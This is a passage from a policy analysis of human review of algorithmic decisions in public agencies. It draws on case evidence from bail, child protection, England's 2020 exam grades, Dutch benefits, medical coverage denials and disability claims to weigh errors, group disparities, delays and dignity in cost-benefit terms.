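Green's account of automation bias may also fit some reviewers better than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges over-rely on risk scores. In Virginia, the effect of the scores shrank over time. Judges more often override advice badly, which Green also reports. That problem needs a different remedy, because warning judges against trusting the machine would not help those whose overrides are already no better than chance.

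### Can training, time and authority improve review?

Defenders of human review reply that most reviewers have worked under poor conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that reviewers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and suffer no career penalty for slowing down the work. It also proposes showing them the system's confidence level and what drove its output. These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

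Human decision-makers need the authority to override software, but that authority is not enough to make decisions more accurate. Judges in a mid-Atlantic city could override the software for any reason, and 90 per cent of them did worse by using that power.

The case for **training** is mostly indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked members of the public and people at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft with AI advice. Nine per cent of the public followed incorrect advice, against 3.9 per cent of the West Point group. The groups differ in many ways besides training, so the gap shows only that some people resist bad advice better than others. Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges in their study gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and suggest teaching other judges to do the same, though nobody has yet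 shown that such teaching works.

The effect of **time** on accuracy has the least direct evidence. Bail hearings in the same city generally lasted under five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from a written report. With more time, they might have decided more accurately or acted on more irrelevant details. An agency could help to answer this with a cheap trial that randomly gives some reviewers twice as long per file.

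More scrutiny of reviewers doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing re-election. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and afterwards they returned to normal. Misconduct rates barely changed throughout, so the judges' extra caution in public view had not made them more accurate.

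In the successful cases, Allegheny's staff could check the family's own records, and the best judges seem to have used relevant facts that the software didn't have. A reviewer with the same information as the software, and less time, can add little. For the energy subsidy, this favours requiring caseworkers to contact the household before they look at the software's result. Green cites research in which people used algorithmic advice better after forming a preliminary view. The hearing required for reasons of dignity might then also prevent errors, although the agency would still have to measure whether it did.

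### Signs that review is nominal

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word to mean advertising a "human in the loop" who has no evident effect. Reviewers can usually detect this from an agency's own records, provided they also consider innocent explanations for the lack of effect.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never override the software | The software is nearly always right | Slip in files with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch |
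| Reviewers spend seconds on each case | Most files are obvious | See whether they slow down for difficult files and open the documents |
| Overrides lower accuracy | Reviewers are correcting something the standard leaves out | Have independent staff recheck a random sample of overrides and confirmations |

The second sign can be extreme. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of some 300,000 claims that they refused with a computer's help. Cigna disputed the report, and there may be an innocent explanation for the speed, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

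Overrides that lower accuracy are a different kind of warning, because the reviewers are intervening but making decisions worse. A high override rate can therefore look healthy and be harmful. At a minimum, reviewers should choose which decisions to override better than chance would. In the energy-subsidy example, picking 90 of the 1,000 terminations at random would restore about 18 subsidies rightly and 72 wrongly. The caseworkers restored 60 rightly and 30 wrongly, so they were clearly exercising judgment. If they had restored only 20 rightly, they would have done barely better than random selection.

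A change in the software can also help test whether officials judge each case for themselves. American immigration officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. In June 2017 it stopped recommending release. Officers who were judging each case for themselves should then have begun to disagree with it much more often. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that their overrides of detention recommendations rose only slightly, and that supervisors became more likely to reverse the releases that officers did order. An agency that logs its software updates and override rates can look for the same pattern.

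None of these checks can detect errors in cases that reviewers never receive. *Beyond accuracy* notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer, however competent the reviewer is. In the energy-subsidy example, the 300 wrongly continued subsidies never reach a caseworker. Sending the same caseworkers a small random sample of renewals, without a label, would show how many such errors there are. It would also give them some files where the right decision is to leave the subsidy alone.

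## Measuring who bears the errors

Suppose an agency moves its energy-subsidy decisions from software to caseworkers. Wrongful denials fall by 60 in one district but rise by 20 in another, where few households speak the caseworkers' language. The total falls by 40, but the second district is worse off. This can happen under any rule if reviewers understand some people better than others, or if only some people know how to ask for a review. An impact assessment should therefore report errors by group as well as in total.

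### Rates, gaps and ratios

Each group needs two error rates:

- The wrongful denial rate is the share of people who qualify whom the agency refuses.
- The wrongful grant rate is the share of people who don't qualify whom the agency approves.

An analyst can compare two groups' error rates by their difference in percentage points or by their ratio, and these two measures can move in opposite directions. If wrongful denials fall from 4 to 1 per cent in the majority and from 8 to 3 per cent in a minority, the difference falls from 4 points to 2, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3.

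No statistical test can settle which of these matters more. Someone concerned with the amount of extra harm will look at the gap, which gives the number of additional people wronged in every hundred. The ratio matters more to someone who suspects that the agency takes less care over the minority. Someone who cares only about how the worst-off group fares would welcome the fall from 8 to 3 per cent whatever happened to the majority. An agency can also close a gap without helping anyone, by wronging more of the majority. A drafter should choose a measure and defend it before seeing the results, because afterwards they could easily pick the most flattering one.

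The choice of denominator is also a moral choice. A household that has just lost its subsidy wants to know how often such refusals are wrong, while one that qualifies and is about to apply wants to know its chance of being wrongly refused. If a smaller share of people qualify in one group than in another, an imperfect process generally cannot give both groups the same figures on all of these measures.

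Many studies report only how often officials act against each group, not how often they are wrong, so a gap between groups might reflect real differences between them. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) addressed this problem by using the near-random assignment of New York City judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct in each group. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk.

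### Human discretion and racial gaps

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate a family. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that staff narrowed the racial gap the score alone would have produced. The county then told the researchers that their data had faults, including unreliable identifiers for some children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with corrected data.

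| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |

The figures for the tool alone assume that the county would have investigated every child above the high-risk line. That would have meant investigating many more families of both races, so the size of the gap depends partly on where the line is. The gap was about the same before the county adopted the tool as afterwards. Staff seem to have stopped the tool from widening the gap, which is a good reason not to let it decide alone, but the figures don't show that staff were fairer with the tool than without it.

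In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. The gap in accuracy between Black and white children was still much larger for the tool alone (13.6 points) than for staff using the tool (5.8). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show whether the tool alone or staff using it are more accurate overall. Staff also told the researchers that they were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

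Software can reduce a gap that staff would otherwise produce. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to a risk score reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations of low-risk children. A low score may have prompted staff to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The staff also said they wanted greater equality, and staff who cared less about equality might respond differently.

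In Kentucky, discretion had the opposite effect. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) describes the state's checklist, which gave defendants points for factors such as a pending case or a missed court date and sorted them into low, moderate and high risk. Judges were already receiving these risk levels in June 2011, when a new law recommended that they demand no money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk.

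Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants in those categories avoided money bail at similar rates. Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Overall, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

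Most of this came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, and once Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded to it, the racial difference shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. It would have been better to find out why judges in certain counties were ignoring the recommendation than to train judges to treat the defendants in front of them alike, which would have missed most of the problem. These figures come from the 2024 version of the study, and the abstract of Albright's 2025 revision no longer mentions race.

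None of these studies tests a language model, so an agency buying one now will have to measure the effect on each group itself.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020 England publicly replaced an algorithm's decisions with human ones nationwide within days. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, including A-levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to select applicants. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students within each grade.

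*Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for most students, the algorithm kept the teachers' ranking but not their grades. It set a spread of grades for each subject at each school from the school's past results and the current students' earlier exam marks, then assigned those grades in rank order. A strong student at a school with weak past results could therefore get a lower grade because of other students' performance. The regulator considered the statistics too weak for groups of fewer than five students, so it used the teachers' grades. For groups of five to 15, it combined the teachers' grades with the algorithm's.

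Students received their results on 13 August. The algorithm's grade matched the teachers' in 59 per cent of cases, was lower in 39 per cent and higher in about 2 per cent. Roughly one student in ten received results three or more grades below the teachers' assessment across all subjects. On 17 August, after a public outcry, Ofqual told the exam boards to give every student the higher of the two grades. That raised at least one grade for 68 per cent of students.

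Under the algorithm, the clearest differences were between types of school. Tes (2020) reported that the share of A and A* grades, the two highest, rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent (private) schools. According to Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020), it rose by 2 points at comprehensives (ordinary state schools) and by only 0.3 at colleges. Independent schools often have small classes, which were wholly or partly exempt from the algorithm. They also already had more students near the top grades, so the exemption may not explain the whole difference. Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020) reported that the regulator had not considered this built-in advantage.

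Differences between students from different backgrounds were less clear. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the algorithm reduced better-off students' grades more at A and A*, and poorer students' grades more at lower grades. Noden and colleagues found no evidence that poorer students were more likely to lose three or more grades, after accounting for school and subject. But because the algorithm adjusted grades school by school, accounting for school removes from the comparison much of the disadvantage it could have caused poorer students, so this result is less reassuring than it appears.

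Lee, Stringer and Zanini (2020), in *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, compared the grades teachers gave in 2020 with earlier exam results. Their data can be used to compare students eligible for free school meals, a common sign of low family income, with those who were not.

| | Exams, 2019 | Algorithm, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A or above:** eligible | 18.1% | 18.0% | 28.4% |
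| **A or above:** not eligible | 24.2% | 25.1% | 36.8% |
| Gap (points) | 6.1 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Ratio | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| **C or above:** eligible | 70.9% | 71.9% | 84.0% |
| **C or above:** not eligible | 77.1% | 78.3% | 88.4% |
| Gap (points) | 6.2 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Ratio | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

The switch to human judgment widened the gap at the top grades and narrowed it at C or above. Measured as a ratio, the switch reduced inequality at both levels. Campaigners on either side could therefore cite accurate figures from this table. The gap between white and Black students also grew at A or above and shrank at C or above.

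Returning to teachers' grades did not remove the advantage of independent schools either. Schools Week's *Private schools got biggest top A-levels boost after grade U-turn* (2020) reported that the share of independent-school entries graded A or above rose from 44.3 per cent in 2019 to 60.9 per cent in 2020, while the state-school share rose from 23 to 35.7 per cent. The gap grew from 21.3 to 25.2 points, although the ratio of the independent share to the state share fell from 1.9 to 1.7. The relative risk of missing an A rose, however, with state-school entries 1.4 times as likely as independent ones to miss it in 2019 and 1.6 times as likely in 2020.

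Averaged over all grades, the gaps between groups changed little. The Department for Education's *16 to 19 performance* reports that the gap between disadvantaged and other students narrowed by just over a twentieth of a grade. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, found that teachers' grades were about half a grade higher than earlier results but followed much the same pattern across groups. They also describe earlier research on teachers' judgments as inconsistent. One study found that teachers gave lower marks than external tests did to 11-year-olds who were Black or on free school meals, while another found that teachers were more likely to overpredict the A-level grades of Black and Asian students.

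Nobody can know how accurate the 2020 grades were, because no student took the cancelled exams. Earlier predictions suggest that teachers' errors were mostly generous. *Calculated grades, predicted grades, forecasted grades and actual A level grades* examined 237,030 A-levels taken by medical school applicants between 2010 and 2018. Teachers had predicted 48.8 per cent of the grades correctly, 44.7 per cent too high and 6.5 per cent too low. Those predictions supported university applications, which gave teachers a reason to be optimistic, so the 2020 grades may have been more careful. Even so, giving everyone the higher of two grades can only correct grades that are too low. It probably reversed many unfair downgrades but also left many students with grades that were too high.

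Lee and colleagues concluded that neither set of grades was systematically biased against disadvantaged students. They tested whether gaps had grown since 2018 and 2019, which treats the gaps in ordinary exams as the acceptable baseline. Records were also missing for 44 per cent of A-level entries from independent schools, so the free-school-meals comparison leaves out many of the students who gained most. An agency needs to check for missing records before it reports a small gap.

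### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered them to repay large sums, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Officials did much of the harm, although people often blame an algorithm.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims officials should check by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model treated nationality as a sign of risk, and ruled this discriminatory. Parents without Dutch nationality could therefore face more checks than others with identical paperwork. Officials, not the model, decided what happened after a check. They stopped the payments, and they demanded the full benefit back from parents who could not account for a small part of the cost.

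In a group of cases known as CAF-11, an overzealous team of investigators wrongly cut off many parents. The journalist Jesse Frederik said of these cases, in a discussion reported by The Correspondent, "That wasn't algorithmic, just human bias." He was speaking in early 2020, before the regulator ruled on the risk model, and his remark describes CAF-11 better than it describes the whole affair.

An analyst studying such a system should measure separately how often each group is checked and how often a check leads to a wrongful denial. Even if officials had treated every parent they checked equally harshly, biased selection would have concentrated the harm on foreign parents. Requiring a person to decide each case would have changed little, since people already did. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, and limiting repayment to the amount in dispute would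 have reduced the harm to everyone selected.

The discussion in The Correspondent mainly concerned SyRI, a separate system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, which a Dutch court had just ruled a breach of human rights. The authorities used it only in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, so it could not have found fraud in rich ones. Any statistics based on those checks would make wrongful grants look like a problem of the poor. Christian van Veen, who contributed to a UN report on digital welfare, added that scale matters, because a prejudiced official can harm only so many people. A forerunner of SyRI analysed the water use of 63,000 people.

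### Rights that people have to claim

Appeals and opt-outs both favour people with time, good advice and confidence dealing with officials. Sometimes the affected person cannot claim the right. Stratton and colleagues note that appeals against errors in England's 2020 grades had to come from schools, so a student depended on the school to act.

Huq argues in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that appeals can make both accuracy and equality worse. Huq expects wealth to be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. Suppose predicted grades already favour wealthy schools. If wealthy parents appeal their children's correct low grades and fallible reviewers raise them, total error rises, and other students at those schools keep their inflated grades.

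Whether appeals raise total error depends on who appeals and how easily reviewers are persuaded. In the energy-subsidy example, caseworkers restore 30 per cent of the wrongly ended subsidies they review and just under 4 per cent of the rightly ended ones. At those rates, appeals add more errors than they correct only if fewer than about one in nine of the people appealing lost the subsidy wrongly. One in five of all terminations is wrong, so the people appealing would need to have much weaker cases than average. But if confident, well-advised people persuaded caseworkers to restore 15 per cent of rightly ended subsidies, the threshold would rise to one in three, and even appeals from a random group of households that lost the subsidy would increase total error.

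Huq's argument could therefore hold in some cases but not in general, and the essay gives no figures on who appeals. The argument about equality needs weaker assumptions. If better-off households appeal more often and succeed at least as often, they get more of the corrections even when total error falls.

Appeals may also influence the original decisions. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) uses a formal model to show that an impartial judge who strongly dislikes being overruled may favour the party with more resources. The model concerns courts, but a caseworker who expects only some kinds of household to challenge decisions has a similar incentive.

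Agencies could replace much of this speculation with data. For every refusal, they would need to record the applicant's group, whether the applicant appealed, and the outcome. They would also need to recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If those refusals are wrong as often as the appealed ones, the decision to appeal has little to do with the merits of the case. Breaking the sample down by income, language and disability would show which groups are left with uncorrected errors.

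### Review on request or review of every refusal

Automatic review reaches households that would never appeal. Under England's 2020 policy change, students similarly got the higher of two existing grades without asking for it. This was easy to do for everyone because it only required comparing the two grades. Having a caseworker reconsider every refusal is much more expensive, and with a fixed number of staff it leaves less time for each file.

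Review on request lets the household supply evidence missing from the software's file, such as a payslip or proof that the agency confused two people with the same name. Automatic review may therefore correct fewer errors per hour of work, though it is likely to spread its benefits more evenly. There seems to be no published trial comparing the two in a benefits programme.

A drafter could also combine them. The agency would contact every household before its subsidy ended, in a language the household understands, and ask whether the main facts were right. A caseworker would then review the files of households that objected or did not reply. Silence may mean that a household accepts the decision, but it may also mean that someone is ill, has moved or cannot read the letter.

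Huq would rely less on individual review and more on compulsory audits or an ombudsman to examine how errors fall across groups. Correcting the software after an audit does not repay people who have already lost money, so the rule should also require the agency to find and repay them without waiting for a claim.

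## Counting harm to health and safety

A household that wrongly loses its heating subsidy in January may spend weeks in a cold home. Another may wrongly lose the subsidy in June. Both count as one error, so an impact assessment also has to estimate the harm errors cause. It should include harm from delay, which can occur even if every decision is correct.

A rule that requires a human decision-maker can affect health and safety by changing which decisions are wrong and how long people wait. Either change can do good or harm.

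| Route | Harm the rule may prevent | Harm the rule may cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Software cuts off a household that qualifies | A worker dismisses a correct warning about a child |
| Waiting | A patient spends months reversing an automated refusal | Claims queue for too few reviewers |

Assessments often leave out the last column. When software wrongly refuses someone, people can see who was harmed and what caused it, but few blame the rule when someone gets sicker waiting in a queue. An analyst who counts only the harm caused by software will conclude that every rule requiring a human decision is good for health.

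### A risk score for child-protection workers

The best evidence on wrong decisions comes from a Colorado county whose child-protection agency must choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe a randomised trial there that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers discussed new reports each weekday morning. Only for randomly chosen households could they look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years.

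The score drew on the family's past records but not the new allegation. Workers had both kinds of information and could ignore the score. They recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

The researchers then checked statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the first report. Children in the group without scores had an average of 0.166 injury admissions each. Access to the score cut this by an estimated 21 per cent, or about 34 admissions per 1,000 children. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 71 fewer admissions to 3 more. The evidence was slightly stronger for an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

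Teams with the score did not investigate more children, or more high-scoring children, than teams without it. They seem to have chosen better which children to investigate, on grounds other than the score. Their investigators found an injury on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent for teams without the score. The health gains came almost entirely from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

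People made every decision in both groups, so the trial compares human decisions made with the score to those made without it. A rule requiring a person to decide would have allowed the better result, but one that also kept the score from workers would have prevented it, leading to perhaps 34 more injury admissions per 1,000 children. A drafter who wants reviewers to work without software, as Colorado's new rules require when someone asks for a review, should treat that as a separate restriction with its own possible harms.

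The trial is weaker evidence against letting software decide alone, because legal constraints ruled out testing that. Grimon and Mills simulated it by assuming that the agency would investigate the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They also assumed, in the software's favour, that skipping the other children whom workers had investigated would have done no harm. Workers with the score still did slightly better under realistic assumptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their advantage depended partly on knowing the allegation. A current language model could read the allegation too, so the result may not hold for newer tools.

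A second trial also suggests that risk scores are useful. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, and later reports of maltreatment fell. But taking a child from home can itself do harm, so an assessment of a similar tool should count the extra placements as well as the fall in reports.

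### Medical coverage denials

An insurer that refuses to pay for treatment can harm a patient, who may never get the treatment or may get it only after an appeal.

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. Under a federal rule that applies to coverage from January 2024, they must decide whether care is medically necessary "based on the circumstances of each specific individual". CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said in a memo that these circumstances include the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Plans may use software to help them decide. InsuranceNewsNet's *CMS*, a news report on the memo, gives the example of a tool that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plan may consider the prediction but may not end care based on the prediction alone.

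CMS gave mainly instrumental reasons. Dobson, in a legal commentary, quotes its objection to software that "doesn't account for an individual's circumstances". Software with the right facts could meet that objection. *CMS Pumps the Brakes on AI for MA Plans* (DeFreitas, 2024) reports that CMS was also concerned that algorithms can worsen discrimination. The political pressure came from particular cases. *AI-Generated Denials*, a law review article, recounts a 2023 investigation by two journalists into plans that used algorithms to cut off care for older people. More than fifty members of Congress later urged CMS to supervise the plans more closely.

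Before the 2024 rule, a Medicare regulation already required a physician or another suitable professional to review any denial on medical grounds. The 2024 rule does not itself require a clinician to make each denial.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more explicit. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent clinician may make that judgment. The bill's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history or needs and that misusing one can have devastating consequences. But California had for years allowed only clinicians to deny care on these grounds. The law's effect on harm should therefore be measured against a system in which a clinician already had to sign denials, perhaps as hastily as Cigna's doctors reportedly did.

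Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, while Nebraska forbids insurers from denying care based solely on AI. The Texas law bars software from making an adverse decision, even in part. Because it covers only adverse decisions, insurers can still approve care automatically, and patients whose requests are plainly justified don't have to wait for a reviewer.

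The evidence on wrongful denials rarely shows whether a person or a machine made the decision. For a 2022 report, the US health department's inspector general had reviewers recheck a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from one week in June 2019. They found that 13 per cent of the refused requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules, as did 18 per cent of the refused payments. The wrongful payment refusals were mostly due to human error in manual reviews and faults in processing systems. The wrongful refusals of advance approval occurred even though the older regulation on clinician review was in force.

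Appeals give a much more alarming figure. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients appealed about 12 per cent of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023 and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals, at least in part, so appeals reversed just under 10 per cent of all refusals. The two sets of figures are compatible if patients and doctors mostly appeal when they have a strong case. A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleges that its tool for predicting nursing care had a 90 per cent error rate, a figure also based on reversals. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A drafter should not quote 80 or 90 per cent as the share of all refusals that are wrong.

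There is little evidence yet that the new rules have helped. KFF found that Medicare Advantage plans denied about 6 per cent of requests in 2023 and nearly 8 per cent in 2024, the federal rule's first year. The increase doesn't prove that the rule failed, because some denials are correct and the mix of requests may have changed. Judging the state laws would require independent doctors to recheck random samples of denials from before and after each law took effect. They should also record how long patients waited, since a law could reduce wrongful denials and still delay urgent care.

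### Waiting for a disability decision

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who can no longer work because of a disability. State examiners make the first decision, normally with a doctor or psychologist. Applicants who are refused can ask for a reconsideration and then a hearing before a judge. The process is slow, and people make the decisions at every stage.

| Stage | Average wait in 2024 | Latest detailed figure |
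|---|---|---|
| First decision | 231 days (October 2023 to August 2024) | 195 days (October 2025 to April 2026) |
| Reconsideration | 230 days (same period) | 241 days (year to September 2025) |
| Hearing | 357 days (October 2023 to April 2024) | 266 days (October 2025 to April 2026) |

Based on the latest figures, someone refused twice would wait about 700 days for a judge's decision, not counting the time it takes to file each appeal.

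First decisions have become faster. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news summary of the agency's results, reports that the average wait fell by 40 days between fiscal years 2024 and 2026. The backlog of initial claims fell from nearly 1.2 million to 911,000. However, the Social Security Administration reported 885,000 pending claims at the end of fiscal year 2025, so the backlog seems to have grown slightly since then.

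In *Testimony by Martin O'Malley* (2024), the agency's commissioner at the time told senators that, by the agency's own estimate, about 30,000 people had died in 2023 while waiting for a decision at one of these stages. That figure doesn't show how many died *because* they were waiting, since many applicants are gravely ill and would have died under the fastest possible process. To estimate the deaths that delay causes, an analyst would have to compare similar applicants who waited for different lengths of time. The economist Alexander Gelber and colleagues found that larger disability payments reduced deaths among lower-income recipients, so going without payments probably causes some deaths. However, they did not study how the length of the wait affected deaths.

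The human-decision requirement explains only part of the wait. Missing medical records and tight budgets also slow claims down. But the Social Security Administration has acknowledged in its staff instructions that requiring clinicians to review first decisions, combined with a shortage of clinicians, contributed to longer waits.

The agency had tried to relax this requirement before, in 1999, when it began letting examiners decide some claims without a clinician's signature. The Social Security Advisory Board's *The Single Decision Maker Pilot* (2015) describes the aim as faster decisions with no loss of accuracy. The pilot was still running in 2015, when Congress ordered the agency to end it. The agency has since adopted a temporary measure that lets qualified examiners, acting alone, approve but not refuse claims from some adults with physical impairments. This speeds up help for people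 with strong claims and keeps the clinician's check on refusals, but it removes a check on wrongful grants.

Software has shortened some waits without making the final decision. Since 2008 the agency has used a predictive model nationally to flag claims that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence is readily available. An experienced examiner gets each flagged claim within one working day and applies the usual standard. Koudou and Dely (2022), in *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, found that state offices took a median of 13 or 14 days to process flagged cases between 2015 and 2020, compared with 83 to 100 days for other cases. Part of that gap is because the flagged cases are easier.

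Faster approval matters a great deal to these applicants. Among adults who applied in fiscal year 2015 and were eventually approved, 32.1 per cent of those with flagged cases died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5 per cent of the others. For those who died within the year, a seven-month wait would have taken up much of the time they had left.

Other improvements can shorten waits whether a person or a machine decides. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) describes a system that gives the agency complete medical records within seconds or minutes. O'Malley described a tool that cut the processing time for online Medicare claims from seven minutes to seven seconds and freed about 40 years of staff time. If an agency could make such changes while keeping a human decision-maker, an analyst should not credit their benefits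 to automating the decision.

### Planning for the reviewers an agency has

A small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 files a month that need a clinician's review, but its clinicians can review only 9,000. The backlog grows by 1,000 files a month. After a year, a new file waits about 40 days for review, and after two years about 80. Reviewers could keep up by spending less time on each file, but then they may be reviewing in name only.

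Staffing can also change after a rule takes effect. The Social Security Administration says its full-time permanent staff fell by 15 per cent, to 48,430, between fiscal year 2024 and April 2026. In November, AARP's *Judge Losses Could Strain Disability System* (2026) reported warnings that losing disability judges could undo recent progress in reducing backlogs.

An assessment should therefore count only the reviewers the agency employs or has the money to hire. It should also include a scenario in which some of them leave. The rule can limit the harm by specifying what happens when a review is late. For example, the agency could continue an existing payment or make a provisional one.

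### Putting deaths and illness in one unit

An analyst needs a common unit to compare a few serious errors with many short delays. The value of a statistical life measures what people would pay for small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. US federal departments have recently used values around that size. Economists derive many of these estimates from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs.

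A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, combines length of life with health. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state of health that people rate at 0.7 counts as 0.7. In its guidance, the UK Treasury values one QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices.

Suppose that going without the energy subsidy lowers one person's health in each household by 0.05 on this scale. Caseworkers who confirm terminations restore 60 wrongly ended subsidies that would otherwise have stayed off for six months each. To do this they leave the applications desk, so 2,000 eligible applicants wait three weeks longer.

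| Effect of the rule | Calculation | QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly ended subsidies restored | 60 × 0.5 years × 0.05 | 1.5 gained |
| New payments delayed | 2,000 × 3/52 years × 0.05 | 5.8 lost |

Here the rule causes a net loss of 4.3 QALYs, worth about £300,000. The harm and benefit would balance if the extra wait were between five and six days, so the agency should find out how long the delay would be before debating how much a QALY is worth. Hiring extra caseworkers would avoid the delay but cost money.

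Assumptions about causes can matter even more when deaths are involved. If waiting caused 1 per cent of the 30,000 deaths among disability claimants in 2023, the harm would be 300 deaths, or $3.9 billion at $13 million per death. At 0.1 per cent, it would be $390 million. Nobody has established which percentage is closer to the truth, so an assessment should give a range.

Analysts can value some harms by the public spending they cause. Grimon and Mills estimated that the risk score prevented the maltreatment of about 20 children. If each case would have cost the public $62,500 in special education, criminal justice and health care, the saving would be $1.25 million, compared with about $280,000 to run the tool for two years. This estimate of the saving leaves out the children's suffering, and it depends on an uncertain estimate of how many children the tool protected.

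The choice of unit can change the result. For a terminally ill claimant, a few additional months of life might count as a small fraction of a QALY, while a standard value of a statistical life would value preventing the death at the full $13 million. Neither figure measures the hardship of spending those months without money. QALYs also give less weight to extending the life of someone whose disability lowers their health rating, which makes them an awkward way to judge a disability programme. US law bars Medicare from using such a measure as a threshold for coverage.

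The value of a statistical life has a related problem. Poorer people can pay less to avoid the same risk, so agencies usually apply one average value to everyone. An analyst shouldn't add the full value of a death to the QALYs lost through it, since that counts the same loss twice. The assessment should list the expected deaths, injuries and days of waiting next to any converted total, so that a reader who rejects the conversion can still use the evidence.

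## Doing the cost-benefit analysis when dignity is one of the benefits

A cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's gains and losses, in money where possible. An analyst can put a rough price on caseworkers' hours, wrongly withheld payments and weeks of ill health. Being heard by a person before losing a heating subsidy has no market price. A good rule may look wasteful if the analyst values this benefit at zero, but treating it as priceless would justify any rule that provides it, regardless of cost.

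California's rules on automated decisions are a useful case because the state published its reasons and estimated the costs of both the draft and the much narrower final version. The rules bind private firms, so a benefits agency can't reuse the figures, but it can learn a lot from how officials arrived at them.

### California's opt-out and the reasons for it

In 2020 California voters approved a law that created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write rules on opting out of automated decisions. The agency proposed the rules in November 2024, narrowed them in May 2025 and adopted them in July. According to the agency, they took effect on 1 January 2026, but firms have until 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

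The rules let people opt out when software alone would make a significant decision about them, unless the firm lets them appeal to a person. The firm must explain beforehand how the software works and how it will make decisions about people who opt out. If the firm relies on the appeal exception, the reviewer must consider the evidence that people send in.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) justifies the opt-out mainly as a way to give people "meaningful information and control" over how firms use the technology on them. The harms it lists are loss of control over personal information, discrimination, and psychological and reputational damage. Preventing discrimination is an instrumental reason. Control is closer to a dignity reason, since someone might want a say even in an accurate decision. But control over one's data is different from being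 heard, because a person who opts out has exercised control even if whoever then decides never speaks to them.

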